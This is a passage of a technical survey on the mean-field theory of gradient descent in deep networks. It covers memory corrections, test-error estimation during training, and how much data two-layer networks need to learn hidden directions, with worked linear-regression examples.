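$$\tau_{1,1}=-\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.125\end{pmatrix}.$$

A larger output from one unit changes the error, which also changes the other unit's gradient. The off-diagonal entries represent this effect, which a separate scalar correction for each unit would omit.

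### Two rounds of the linear example

Linear regression provides a check, because we already know the answers from random matrix theory and the scalar mean-field equations. The network has two layers, one hidden unit, an identity activation and a second weight held at 1. As before, $\delta=2$, $\eta=0.5$, the label noise has variance 0.25, $\mu_*$ has length 1, and the first layer starts at zero. The pre-gradient is then the residual, $\mathsf S=\Theta-G_*-\xi$.

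In round 1 the outputs are zero, so $\mathsf S^{(1)}=-(G_*+\xi)$. The residual has slope $1$ with respect to the output and $-1$ with respect to $G_*$, so $\tau_{1,1}=-0.5$ and $\iota_1=0.5$. The drift is therefore $0.5\,\mu_*$ (after division by $\sqrt d$), and the noise variance is $\frac{0.25}{2}\times1.25=0.156$. The drift falls short of the target by half the target's length, so the squared weight error is $0.25+0.156=0.406$, as expected.

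The direct calculation split this error into 0.375 from signal not yet learned and 0.031 from absorbed label noise. The recursion counts 0.125 of the 0.375 as noise, although label noise doesn't cause it. It comes from the first step, which moves the weights along $S\mu_*$, where $S$ is the sample covariance matrix. In a finite sample, this vector is $\mu_*$ plus a random error of squared length $1/\delta$.

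Memory enters in round 2. The output on a training example is

$$\Theta^{(2)}=G^{(2)}-0.25\,\big(G^{(1)}-G_*-\xi\big),$$

so the new residual has slope $-0.25$ with respect to $G^{(1)}$ and $-0.75$ with respect to $G_*$. The results are:

| Quantity | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses $\tau_{t,1}$ and $\tau_{t,2}$ | −0.5 | 0.125 and −0.5 |
| Information parameter $\iota_t$ | 0.5 | 0.375 |
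| Drift, divided by $\sqrt d$ | $0.5\,\mu_*$ | $0.625\,\mu_*$ |
| Accumulated noise variance $\Omega_{t,t}$ | 0.156 | 0.139 |
| Squared weight error | 0.406 | 0.279 |

The last value again matches the direct calculation. Without the memory correction, $\iota_2$ would be 0.5 and the drift would reach $0.75\,\mu_*$. The second step actually adds less new information about $\mu_*$, because the weights have already adapted to these particular examples.

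Now let the second weight train as well, also with a learning rate of 0.5. All first-layer outputs are zero in the first step, so the second weight stays at 1. In the second step its gradient is

$$\mathbb E\big[\Theta^{(2)}\big(\Theta^{(2)}-G_*-\xi\big)\big]=0.734-0.813=-0.078,$$

and the weight rises to 1.039. The moments of the Marchenko–Pastur law give the same number. Using $G^{(2)}$ in place of $\Theta^{(2)}$ would give 1.047, so the deeper layers need the memory correction too, even though they themselves have no noise.

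### Recovering the hidden direction from the updates

Han and Xu found a practical use for the responses in models with a single weight vector. According to the equation for $b^{(t)}$, each observed update is a known combination of past weights, plus a multiple of $\mu_*$, plus Gaussian noise. Collect the numbers $\tau_{t,s}$ in a triangular matrix $\tau$. Inverting it isolates $\mu_*$:

$$w^{(t-1)}+\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}(\tau^{-1})_{t,s}\,\nabla\mathcal L\big(w^{(s-1)}\big)\approx \beta_t\,\mu_*+\text{Gaussian noise}.$$

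A statistician can compute the left side during the run by estimating the entries of $\tau$ from the training data. In linear regression $\beta_t=1$, and the squared length of the noise is the test error of $w^{(t-1)}$ divided by $\delta$. For the example, this is $1.25/2=0.625$ with one gradient and $0.656/2=0.328$ with two. The weights are still shrunk towards zero at that point, but the corrected weights are centred on $\mu_*$. This gives confidence intervals for the entries of $\mu_*$ at every step, whether or not training converges. For a nonlinear model, $\beta_t$ is unknown, and estimating it requires knowledge of the model.

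The sum includes every past gradient. Han and Xu contrast this with approximate message passing, which may need only its two latest iterates to restore Gaussian behaviour on this kind of data. Gradient descent has no built-in correction, so the effects of reusing the data accumulate over the whole run.

### What the theorem guarantees

Han and Imaizumi's main theorem connects the recursion to an actual training run. Fix a number of steps $t$ and let $W_{1,i}^{(s)}$ be the $i$-th row of the first-layer weights. For smooth enough functions $\psi_i$ that grow at most quadratically,

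$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\psi_i\big(\sqrt d\,W_{1,i}^{(0)},\dots,\sqrt d\,W_{1,i}^{(t)}\big)\approx\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb E\,\psi_i\big(b_i^{(0)},\dots,b_i^{(t)}\big),\qquad b_i^{(s)}=D_{s,i}+\sum_{r\le s}\rho_{s,r}Z^{(r)} .$$

Since $\psi_i$ may vary by coordinate, the theorem also covers averages over part of the network, such as the half of the inputs for which $\mu_*$ has its largest entries. A matching statement holds for averages over the training examples, comparing the actual outputs $XW_1^{(t-1)}$ with $\Theta^{(t)}$. Every entry of the deeper weights $W_\alpha^{(s)}$ converges to the corresponding entry of $V_\alpha^{(s)}$, so they need no averaging.

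The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The ratio $\delta$ stays between two fixed positive numbers, and the width and depth stay fixed.
- The entries of the inputs are independent, with mean zero, variance one and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They need not all have the same distribution.
- The learning rates stay bounded, but they may differ between layers and between steps.
- The activation functions have four bounded derivatives. The link function has three derivatives, and it and they grow no faster than some power of their argument.
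- The starting weights are independent of the data.
- The entries of $\sqrt d\,\mu_*$, $\sqrt d\,W_1^{(0)}$ and the label noise, as well as the starting weights of the deeper layers, grow at most like a very small power of $d$.

The last condition excludes a hidden direction with a single nonzero entry. With such a direction, the label would depend on one entry of the input, which may be far from Gaussian, whereas a projection that mixes many independent entries is close to Gaussian whatever their distribution. The independence condition is the hardest to satisfy in practice. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the theorem does not apply directly to image data.

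Han and Imaizumi expect the theory to extend without much difficulty to several hidden directions, added noise, and batches that contain a fixed fraction of the data. They leave out the proofs to keep the notation manageable.

The theorem allows fixed starting weights, so it covers the orthogonal ones that some practitioners prefer. Tensor programs, by contrast, require independent random starting weights. The recursion takes the actual starting values as input, so two runs with different random seeds can have different predicted curves even as $n$ and $d$ go to infinity. For Gaussian starting weights, this difference comes from the deeper layers, because the overlaps among the first-layer weight vectors converge as $d$ grows, while a deeper layer's $q\times q$ weight matrix stays random when $q$ is fixed.

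The bound on the error is much weaker than the limit itself. It has the form

$$(C\varkappa)^{c_t}\,d^{-1/c_t},$$

where $\varkappa$ bounds the sizes in the last condition and the constant $c_t$ depends on the number of steps, the width and the depth. Han and Imaizumi do not calculate $c_t$. They say that the proof would allow it, but that the result would probably be far from the best possible. If $c_t$ were 10, for example, the factor $d^{-1/c_t}$ would still be 0.25 at $d=1{,}000{,}000$. The theorem therefore establishes the limit for any fixed number of steps, but it gives no useful estimate of the error for a particular network, and it does not cover training until convergence.

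### Replacing the deeper weights by their predictions

To prove the theorem, Han and Imaizumi compare the real run with an auxiliary one. The auxiliary run uses the same data but replaces the actual deeper weights in the first-layer update with the predicted weights $V^{(t-1)}$. Because these predictions are constants, the auxiliary run is a general first-order method, and a matrix version of Han's theorem gives its limit.

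The auxiliary run has to be built one step at a time, because the next update is defined only after the predicted outputs in step $t$ have determined $V^{(t)}$. At each step, the proof bounds the distance between the two runs. In the real network, the gradient of a deeper layer is an average over the actual outputs. These are close to the auxiliary outputs if the two runs have stayed close so far, and Han's theorem shows that the average over the auxiliary outputs is close to its expectation. The distance after step $t$ is therefore at most a constant or a power of $\log d$ times the distance after step $t-1$, plus a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. Repeating this argument over many steps is one reason the final bound deteriorates.

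The squared loss causes another difficulty because the slope of $\mathsf S$ grows with the size of the error, while Han's theorem requires functions with bounded derivatives. Han and Imaizumi cut off $\mathsf S$ at a level that grows like a power of $\log d$. They show that, except with probability of order $d^{-100}$, the entries of the auxiliary run stay small enough for the cut-off to make no difference. The theorem can therefore cover the squared loss with unbounded labels, which Montanari and Wang's conditions for two-layer networks did not allow.

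### Why this is not lazy training

Unlike in lazy training, the movement of the weights does not vanish in the limit. The theorem gives

$$\lVert W_1^{(t)}-W_1^{(0)}\rVert^2\approx\frac1d\lVert D_t-D_0\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Omega_{t,t},$$

and each deeper layer moves by about $\lVert V_\alpha^{(t)}-W_\alpha^{(0)}\rVert$. All these distances are typically of order one, like the starting weights themselves.

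Suppose the linear example started from a random weight vector of length 1 instead of zero. The first step would halve this vector and add $0.5\,\mu_*$, which contributes 0.5 to the squared distance moved. The residuals would have variance 2.25, so the noise would contribute $0.125\times2.25=0.281$. A single step would therefore move the weights by $\sqrt{0.781}=0.88$, almost their starting length.

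Han and Imaizumi also measured how far the weights moved from their starting values in simulated networks with 300 examples, 600 input dimensions, ten units per layer and a learning rate of 2. Over 70 steps, the weights in the first layer and the other shallow layers moved substantially in networks with two, three and five layers. The movement looked smaller on the plot for the five-layer network, which they attribute to unstable updates in its last layer that were much larger than those in the other layers.

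The weights can move far without the network learning the hidden direction. If the link function is even and the starting weights have no overlap with $\mu_*$, the symmetry seen in phase retrieval makes $\iota_t$ zero in every round, at any depth. The drift then consists only of combinations of the starting weight vectors.

### When examples far outnumber dimensions

Han and Imaizumi show that the memory correction to the outputs, the responses $\tau_{t,s}$ to earlier steps, and the noise covariance $\Sigma$ all shrink at least as fast as $1/\delta$. Without these terms, training reduces to gradient descent on the population risk (the expected loss over the whole data distribution), as it does with two layers.

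To see why, write $\bar W$ for the weights of a network trained on the population risk with standard Gaussian inputs $z$. The first-layer gradient is the expectation of $z$ times the pre-gradient. For Gaussian inputs, integration by parts turns this into an average of slopes:

$$\mathbb E\big[z\,\mathsf S^\top\big]=\bar W_1\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial\mathsf S}{\partial u}\Big]^\top+\mu_*\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial\mathsf S}{\partial w}\Big]^\top,$$

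where $u=\bar W_1^\top z$ and $w=\mu_*\cdot z$. Multiplying the two average slopes by $-\eta_1$ gives $\bar\tau_t$ and $\bar\iota_t$, so the update is

$$\bar W_1^{(t)}=\bar W_1^{(t-1)}\big(I+\bar\tau_t^\top\big)+\mu_*\,\bar\iota_t^\top .$$

This is the equation for the drift without its memory terms. The deeper layers take the same kind of step as before, but with $u$ in place of the corrected outputs. The recursion is deterministic, and each state depends only on the previous one.

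In the linear example with the original zero initialization, population training brings the weights to $0.5\,\mu_*$ after one step and $0.75\,\mu_*$ after two. With finite data, the drift after two steps is $(0.75-0.25/\delta)\,\mu_*$, and the noise variance after one step is $0.3125/\delta$. At $\delta=2$ the drift is $0.625\,\mu_*$ and the noise variance is 0.156, while at $\delta=200$ they are $0.749\,\mu_*$ and 0.0016.

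For deep networks, a second theorem of Han and Imaizumi bounds the distance between real and population training, in every layer and for a fixed number of steps, by a constant times

$$\delta^{c_t}\,d^{-1/c_t}+\delta^{-1/c_t}\qquad(\delta\ge1).$$

The second term requires a large $\delta$, but the first requires $\delta$ to be small compared with $d^{1/c_t^2}$. The result therefore holds if $n$ and $d$ first go to infinity at a fixed ratio and the ratio grows afterwards, or if the ratio grows very slowly with $d$. It does not cover a data set of size $d^2$, even though one would expect population training to be an even better approximation there.

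Han and Imaizumi motivate this limit with practical networks, but several of these have moderate ratios by their own figures. With 1.3 million training images, $\delta$ is about 9 for ResNet-152 and about 1.3 for EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier whose inputs have about a million numbers. Only GPT-3, with 300 billion training tokens and an assumed input dimension of 25 million, has a ratio in the thousands. At a ratio of 1.3, terms of order $1/\delta$ are as large as the terms that population training keeps.

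## Deep networks: the test error and the form of the learned function

The recursion for the weights also gives the errors. Han and Imaizumi prove that after $t$ steps

$$\mathcal E_{\text{train}}^{(t)}\approx\mathbb E\,\mathsf R\big(\Theta^{(t+1)},G_*,V^{(t)}\big)^2,\qquad \mathcal E_{\text{test}}^{(t)}\approx\mathbb E\,\mathsf R\big(G^{(t+1)},G_*,V^{(t)}\big)^2 .$$

The residual map $\mathsf R$ passes first-layer outputs through the predicted deeper weights and subtracts the label. As with two layers, the formulas for training and test error differ only in the first-layer outputs, which are $\Theta^{(t+1)}$ for a training example and $G^{(t+1)}$ for a new input. The entire generalization gap therefore comes from the memory correction.

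The conditions and the form of the error bound are the same as for the weights. The new input need not be Gaussian. The proof replaces its entries with Gaussian ones, one at a time. No single entry has a large weight, so each replacement changes the expected squared error by about $d^{-3/2}$, and all $d$ replacements together change it by about $1/\sqrt d$.

An expansion in $1/\delta$ shows what the gap depends on. The pre-gradient map $\mathsf S$ is the derivative of half the squared residual with respect to the first-layer outputs, so to first order

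$$\mathcal E_{\text{test}}^{(t)}-\mathcal E_{\text{train}}^{(t)}\approx\frac{2\eta_1}{\delta}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbb E\Big[\mathsf S\big(G^{(t+1)},G_*,V^{(t)}\big)^{\!\top}\rho_{t,s}\,\mathsf S^{(s)}\Big].$$

The gap is positive as long as an example still pulls the weights in the same direction as before. For one step of the linear example ($\delta=2$, $\eta=0.5$, noise variance 0.25), the first-order term is 0.375. The exact gap is $0.656-0.359=0.297$, and the second-order term accounts for the difference.

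The gap can also be negative. With $\eta=1$ in the same example, the first step overshoots, and the training error of 0.938 is higher than the test error of 0.875. Longer training would diverge at this learning rate.

### Estimating the test error during training

Evaluating these formulas requires the link function, the noise and the length of $\mu_*$, which are unknown in practice. But apart from the matrices $\rho_{t,s}$, the memory correction consists of pre-gradients that back-propagation computes anyway. Han and Imaizumi therefore add the correction back to the actual first-layer outputs:

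$$\hat U^{(t)}=XW_1^{(t)}+\frac{\eta_1}{\delta}\sum_{s=1}^{t}P^{(s)}\hat\rho_{t,s}^{\top}.$$

Here $P^{(s)}$ is the $n\times q$ matrix of first-layer pre-gradients in step $s$, and $\hat\rho_{t,s}$ estimates $\rho_{t,s}$. The rows of $\hat U^{(t)}$, paired with the training labels, are distributed like the first-layer outputs and labels of new examples. Passing these rows through the current deeper layers and averaging the squared errors gives an estimate of the test error.

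The linear example shows how this works. Training starts from zero weights, so the first pre-gradients are $-Y$, where $Y$ is the vector of labels, and $\rho_{1,1}=1$. The estimate after one step is

$$\frac1n\Big\lVert\Big(1+\frac{\eta}{\delta}\Big)Y-Xw^{(1)}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The Marchenko–Pastur moments give $\lVert Y\rVert^2/n=1.25$, $Y\cdot Xw^{(1)}/n=0.8125$ and $\lVert Xw^{(1)}\rVert^2/n=0.734$. With $\eta/\delta=0.25$ the estimate is therefore

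$$1.25^2\times1.25-2\times1.25\times0.8125+0.734=0.656,$$

which is the true test error. Without the extra $\eta/\delta$, the same expression gives the training error, 0.359.

In this case, training without example $i$ would remove its contribution $\eta\,y_ix_i/n$ from the weights and lower the output on $x_i$ by $\eta\,y_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2/n\approx(\eta/\delta)\,y_i$. The corrected output is thus what a model trained without example $i$ would predict for it. This is leave-one-out cross-validation, which normally requires training the model $n$ times, but the estimator approximates it in a single run.

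After two steps, the first example's influence has partly faded, with $\rho_{2,1}=0.5$. The estimate becomes $\frac1n\lVert1.375\,Y-0.25\,Xw^{(1)}-Xw^{(2)}\rVert^2=0.529$, again the true value.

In a nonlinear network the matrices $\rho_{t,s}$ have to come from the data. They follow from the responses $\tau_{t,s}$, and these depend on the slopes of the pre-gradient. For a network with $q=1$, let $s_i^{(t)}$ be the slope $\partial\mathsf S/\partial u$ for example $i$ in step $t$. By the chain rule,

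$$\hat\tau_{t,t}=-\frac{\eta_1}{n}\sum_i s_i^{(t)}\ \ (t=1,2),\qquad \hat\tau_{2,1}=\frac{\eta_1^2}{\delta n}\sum_i s_i^{(1)}s_i^{(2)} .$$

The second formula holds because a shift of the first output changes the first pre-gradient, which changes the second output through the memory correction. In the linear example all slopes are 1, and the formulas give the familiar values $-0.5$ and $0.125$. For more steps and units, Han and Imaizumi collect the slopes of example $i$, multiplied by the learning rate, in a block-diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$ and compute

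$$\hat\tau=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(I+\frac1\delta\,\Lambda_i\,\hat\rho^{-}\Big)^{-1}\Lambda_i,$$

where $\hat\rho^-$ contains the estimates of $\rho$ from earlier steps, shifted down by one step.

Computing the slopes $\partial\mathsf S/\partial u$ does not require the link function either, because the hidden projection and the noise enter them only through the label in the residual. The slope with respect to the hidden projection, however, contains the derivative of the link function, so recovering $\mu_*$ in a nonlinear model requires extra knowledge.

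Han and Imaizumi prove that the estimate converges to the true test error at every fixed step, whether or not training converges. Someone training a network could use it to choose a learning rate or a stopping time without setting data aside. The estimate still relies on the input entries being independent with variance one, because the factor $1/\delta$ comes from $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\approx d$.

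The extra computation also grows quickly with the width, because each example has a $q\times q$ matrix of slopes in every step. With 300 examples and ten units, this is 30,000 numbers per step. With the 1.3 million images and the width of 2,048 that Han and Imaizumi list for ResNet-152, it would be about 5.5 trillion.

Han and Imaizumi credit Bellec and Tan with the first estimators of this kind, for gradient descent on convex losses in linear models with Gaussian data. Han and Xu extended the idea to nonconvex losses, non-Gaussian data and logistic regression, where the corrections are single numbers instead of matrices. Their estimate remains valid under some misspecification, such as when a linear model is trained on data from a nonlinear single-index model. The network version goes further, since its algorithm doesn't use the single-index form at all. Han and Imaizumi conjecture that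 it works for a broader class of regression functions, but they don't know how broad.

### Simulations with narrow networks

Han and Imaizumi tested the estimator in the same simulations they used to measure how far the weights moved. These used 300 examples with 600 input dimensions, and networks of two, three or five layers with ten logistic units per hidden layer. The link function was tanh, and the label noise had variance 0.25. They repeated each 70-step run 120 times.

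The estimate closely matched the true test error at every step and depth. In the two-layer network, both began to rise at around step 40, so using the estimate alone to decide when to stop training would have given about the right stopping time.

They ran the experiments with Gaussian inputs and with inputs from a rescaled $t$-distribution with ten degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the theorem allows, but the estimate worked equally well. When they removed the label noise, the estimate varied much less between repetitions.

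A further experiment used ten hidden directions instead of one, with noiseless labels $\tanh(\lVert U_*x\rVert)$ for a random $10\times d$ matrix $U_*$. The estimate again followed the test error for $\delta=0.5$, 1 and 2. However, the vector $U_*x$ has ten entries with variance close to 1, so its length is usually about 3, where tanh is almost flat, and the noiseless label is above 0.9 for more than 99% of inputs. The experiment shows that the estimator can follow a network fitting noise around a nearly constant label, but it provides little evidence about a network that learns several directions.

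### Where the estimator fails

Two changes to the setup caused the estimator to fail. One was the ReLU activation. Han and Imaizumi set its second derivative to zero everywhere, which ignores the jump in slope at the kink. In noiseless experiments over 50 steps, the estimate fluctuated strongly, and its average slowly drifted from the true test error. A smoothed ReLU, with a quadratic piece between 0 and 1, did not cause this problem, although its second derivative still jumps. This agrees with their conjecture that the estimator needs only an activation function whose first derivative is Lipschitz.

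Han and Imaizumi also increased the width, training two-layer networks with $q/n=0.1$, 0.2 and 0.5, or 30, 60 and 150 hidden units for 300 examples. The estimate moved further from the true test error as the width grew. They conclude that wide networks need further corrections, but consider the failure mainly of theoretical interest because practical networks are narrow relative to their data.

The theory probably fails here because it replaces random $q\times q$ matrices by their averages. For example, the noise part of the first-layer weights is a random $d\times q$ matrix, and averaging the overlaps between its columns gives a relative error of order $\sqrt{q/d}$. With $d=600$, this error is about 0.13 for ten units and 0.5 for 150. Averaging over examples gives similar errors of order $\sqrt{q/n}$.

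So the width should be small compared with both the sample size and the input dimension. The experiments cannot show which ratio matters more, because $n$ and $d$ stayed fixed while $q$ grew. The learning rate may also matter. One update of the output weights changes the network's output by an amount proportional to $q$, so at a fixed learning rate the wider networks took larger effective steps. Repeating the experiment with 30 units and ten times as many examples and dimensions would help separate these explanations. The theory predicts that the discrepancy would shrink.

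The case for narrow practical networks depends on which ratio one uses. The table compares the widths that Han and Imaizumi list with the sample size, with their input dimension, and with the number of inputs that a single unit near the input actually reads:

| Network | Width | Width / sample size | Width / listed input dimension | Inputs read by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 147 |
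| EfficientNet-B7 | 640 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 27 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 768 |
| GPT-3 | 12,000 | 0.00000004 | 0.0005 | about 12,000 |

Relative to the sample size, all four networks are far narrower than those for which the estimator failed. Their width is also small relative to the listed input dimension, but that dimension counts a whole image or text, while all four networks apply their first-layer weights to one small piece of the input at a time. The image classifier ViT-L/16, for instance, cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values each, and its first layer maps the 768 numbers in each patch to 1,024. In the theory, $d$ is the number of entries in a first-layer weight vector, so the width is at least comparable to $d$ in all four networks.

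The argument therefore holds for the ratio of width to sample size and fails for the ratio of width to input dimension. It best fits a fully connected network with a few hundred units and a very long input, such as a list of gene measurements.

### The effective signal and the effective link function

The recursion also describes the function that the network computes after $t$ steps. Let $\mathsf H_t$ be the part of the network after the first layer, with the predicted weights $V^{(t)}$. For a fresh Gaussian input $x$, Han and Imaizumi show that

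$$f_{W^{(t)}}(x)\;\overset{d}{\approx}\;\mathsf H_t\Big(U_{\text{eff}}^{(t)\top}x+\Omega_{t,t}^{1/2}Z\Big),\qquad U_{\text{eff}}^{(t)}=\mu_*\,m_t^\top+W_1^{(0)}M_t^\top ,$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian vector of length $q$, independent of $x$. They call $\mathsf H_t$ the effective link function and $U_{\text{eff}}^{(t)}$ the effective signal. The effective signal is the drift $D_t$ divided by $\sqrt d$. Its coefficients start at $m_0=0$ and $M_0=I$ and follow

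$$m_t=m_{t-1}+\sum_{r=1}^{t}\tau_{t,r}\,m_{r-1}+\iota_t,\qquad M_t=M_{t-1}+\sum_{r=1}^{t}\tau_{t,r}\,M_{r-1}.$$

The vector $m_t$ measures how much of the hidden direction each first-layer unit has learned, and $M_t$ measures how much of the starting weights remains. If the linear example starts from a random weight vector $w^{(0)}$, the effective signal is $0.5\,\mu_*+0.5\,w^{(0)}$ after one step and $0.625\,\mu_*+0.375\,w^{(0)}$ after two.

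The Gaussian term comes from a component of the first-layer weights that depends on the particular training sample. The projection of $x$ onto this component is as unpredictable as noise given only $\mu_*$ and the starting weights, although the trained network always gives the same output for the same input. As $\delta$ goes to infinity, this component disappears and the effective signal approaches that of population training.

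The symbol $\overset{d}{\approx}$ means that the two sides have nearly the same distribution when $x$ is drawn at random, not that they are close for each $x$. In the linear example with a zero start, the output after one step has variance $0.25+0.156=0.406$. A weight vector of the same length orthogonal to $\mu_*$ would give the same output distribution, but its test error would be $1.25+0.406=1.656$ instead of 0.656. The output distribution alone therefore does not determine whether the network has learned the right direction. The test-error formula distinguishes the two cases because it uses the joint distribution of the first-layer outputs and the hidden projection.

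Han and Imaizumi describe the learned model as again a single-index function, even though the network was not designed for single-index data. This is accurate if the starting weights are zero or training has erased them. Otherwise the effective signal has $q$ columns, which generally point in different directions, and the model is a multi-index function. By construction, a network with $q$ first-layer units depends on its input through at most $q$ projections. The theorem further shows that the predictable part of these projections involves only $\mu_*$ and the starting weight vectors.

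They also compare the result with regularized linear regression, where a fitted coefficient behaves like a fixed function applied to the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise. They apply this description to the fitted model's predictions instead of its coefficients. For ridge regression, it holds for both because the function only scales down its argument. For the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, it holds only for the coefficients. The lasso's function would set many predictions to exactly zero, but each prediction is a sum over many inputs and is Gaussian when the inputs are Gaussian.

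### Link function, convergence and sample size

The theorem does not imply that the effective link function $\mathsf H_t$ approximates the true link function $\varphi_*$. For inputs with the same hidden projection $z$, the network's average output is the average of $\mathsf H_t$ over values scattered around $m_tz$, where the scatter comes from the remaining starting weights and the noise. The network recovers the link function only if this average output approaches $\varphi_*(z)$ and the spread of outputs around it vanishes. In the linear example with a zero start, the average output after one step is $0.5z$, while the true link function is $z$.

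The theorem also does not show that training converges. Han and Imaizumi leave open whether the effective signal and link function approach the true ones as the number of steps grows, even in the simpler limit of large $\delta$. A fixed number of steps can be too few to see any learning. In phase retrieval from a random start, the limit equations keep $m_t$ at zero, but in a real network the initial overlap with $\mu_*$ is about $1/\sqrt d$ and can grow from step to step.

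Han (2025), in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent*, calls this short time range a major limitation of mean-field theory and addresses it for models with a single weight vector and a large $\delta$. In this setting, the weights stay close to those of population training with Gaussian inputs, which follows two scalar equations. The general result holds for up to a small multiple of $\log d$ steps. A longer range requires further assumptions, because nonconvex gradient descent can diverge soon afterwards.

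When population training converges, the approximation can last until the end of training. Han uses this to prove that phase retrieval from a random start succeeds for many input distributions, not only Gaussian ones, if $\delta$ is much larger than $d$, which means many more than $d^2$ examples. For ratios that are large but much smaller than $d$, his experiments suggest that the outcome can depend on the input distribution. The conditions under which the mean-field equations at a fixed ratio $\delta$ stay valid over long training are still unknown.

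The theorem for deep networks also does not give a sample complexity, the number of examples that gradient descent needs to learn a given link function. It shows that the noise in the learned function vanishes as $\delta$ grows, but less noise does not guarantee a larger $m_t$. In the phase-retrieval example, $m_t$ stays at zero however large $\delta$ is.

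## Learning hidden directions: how much data a two-layer network needs

Under the mean-field equations for phase retrieval, the weights stay uncorrelated with the hidden direction at every fixed step, however large $\delta$ is. Yet gradient descent often finds that direction in practice. Montanari and Wang explain how, and predict how much data a two-layer network needs to do so. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that the labels $y$ depend on $k$ hidden projections $z_1,\dots,z_k$ and noise. Full-batch gradient descent trains the first layer from random unit vectors. Learning a direction here means weak recovery, in which the weights reach an overlap with the direction that does not shrink as $d$ grows.

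### Easy and hard directions

A single hidden direction $\mu_*$ is easy if some function $T$ of the label correlates with the hidden projection $z$, so that $\mathbb E[T(y)z]\neq0$. It can then be found without gradient descent, by computing the average $\frac1n\sum_iT(y_i)x_i$. This average has a component $\mathbb E[T(y)z]$ along $\mu_*$ and random errors in the other directions, whose total squared length is about $\mathbb E[T(y)^2]/\delta$. For $y=z$ and $T(y)=y$, one example for every ten dimensions ($\delta=0.1$) gives the average a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{11}\approx0.30$ with $\mu_*$.

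For $y=z^2$ no such function exists. A label of 4 is equally likely to come from $z=2$ and $z=-2$, so the average of $z$ given the label is always zero, which makes this direction hard. Efficient algorithms can find a hard direction, but only if $\delta$ exceeds some threshold, so "hard" here does not refer to computational complexity.

With several hidden directions, a set of them is hard if their projections average to zero given the label and all the other hidden projections. The largest such set spans the hard subspace, and the directions orthogonal to it are easy. For example, if $y=\tanh z_1+\tanh z_2$, swapping $z_1$ and $z_2$ reverses the sign of $z_1-z_2$ but changes neither the label nor $z_1+z_2$, so the difference is hard and the sum is easy. The same symmetry causes Saad and Solla's plateau, where the student has learned the sum of the teacher's directions but none of the differences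 between them.

### What a fixed number of steps can learn

For one neuron and one hard direction $\mu_*$, a gradient step moves the neuron's weights along $\mu_*$ by $-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_iF_iz_i$, where $F_i$ is the pre-gradient of example $i$ and $z_i$ its hidden projection. At the start, $F_i$ depends on the label and on the neuron's projection $w\cdot x_i$, which is independent of $z_i$. Averaging over $w\cdot x_i$ leaves a function of the label alone, which has zero correlation with $z_i$ by the definition of a hard direction.

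At the next step, training has already changed the projections, so each is now a Gaussian part, still independent of $z_i$, plus a memory correction proportional to the earlier pre-gradient. The new pre-gradient therefore still depends on $z_i$ only through the label, and the same argument applies at every later step. The ratio $\delta$ affects the size of the memory correction but not this dependence, so more data per dimension does not help. Montanari and Wang also prove that post-processing the weights from all the steps so far with any bounded, continuous function, applied row by row, gives a result that is uncorrelated with the hard directions in the limit.

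Easy directions can be learned in a fixed number of steps, but sometimes only by reusing data. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) give the example $y=z^3-3z$ in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. Here $\mathbb E[yz]=0$, so the network learns nothing about $\mu_*$ in the first step. With fresh data it learns nothing in the second step either, and stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step needs on the order of $d^2$ examples. With reused data, the memory correction adds a multiple of $y$ to the neuron's projection. The second pre-gradient then contains $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$, whose expansion includes $y^2$ and $y^3$. Since $\mathbb E[y^3z]=324$ is nonzero, the network can learn about $\mu_*$ in the second step.

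Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress, because the first step usefully changes the outputs on the training examples before the weights have any overlap with $\mu_*$. In their simulations with $d=5{,}000$ and $n=15{,}000$, one ReLU neuron learned the direction in two steps when it reused its data, but learned nothing from fresh batches. For the even function $y=z^4-6z^2+3$, neither method made progress. Their theorem for two steps disproved a conjecture that functions like $z^3-3z$ would still require at least about $d^{3/2}$ examples when data is reused.

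### A downhill direction in the Hessian

To learn a hard direction, the network must amplify an initial overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, which the mean-field limit ignores. Whether this overlap grows depends on the curvature of the training loss. Once the gradient is small, a small displacement $e$ of the weights changes by $-\eta He$ in each step, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If $H$ has an eigenvalue $-c<0$, the component of $e$ along its eigenvector grows by a factor of $1+\eta c$ per step. The time for the overlap to reach order one therefore grows like $\log d$. At 10% growth per step, it takes about 48 steps for $d=10{,}000$ and 72 for $d=1{,}000{,}000$.

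For a single neuron the Hessian is a weighted sample covariance matrix,

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,x_ix_i^\top,\qquad g_i=\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial (w\cdot x_i)} .$$

The weights $g_i$ can be negative. In the phase-retrieval example with output $v^2/2$, where $v=w\cdot x$, they are $g=(3v^2-z^2)/2$. Suppose that data are unlimited, that $w$ has squared length $r$, and that it has no overlap with $\mu_*$. The curvature is then

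$$\mathbb E[gz^2]=\frac{3r-3}{2}\ \text{ along }\mu_*,\qquad \mathbb E[g]=\frac{3r-1}{2}\ \text{ in directions orthogonal to both }w\text{ and }\mu_* .$$

Gradient descent shrinks the weights until $r=1/3$. There the curvature is $-1$ along $\mu_*$ and zero in the orthogonal directions, so this point is a saddle and the loss decreases only towards $\mu_*$ or $-\mu_*$.

With limited data, the eigenvalues of $H$ spread out over an interval, as in the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the hidden direction's curvature is not low enough to stand out from this interval, the lowest eigenvectors are essentially random and do not steer gradient descent toward the hidden direction. Above a critical ratio, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and its eigenvector has a definite overlap with $\mu_*$. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

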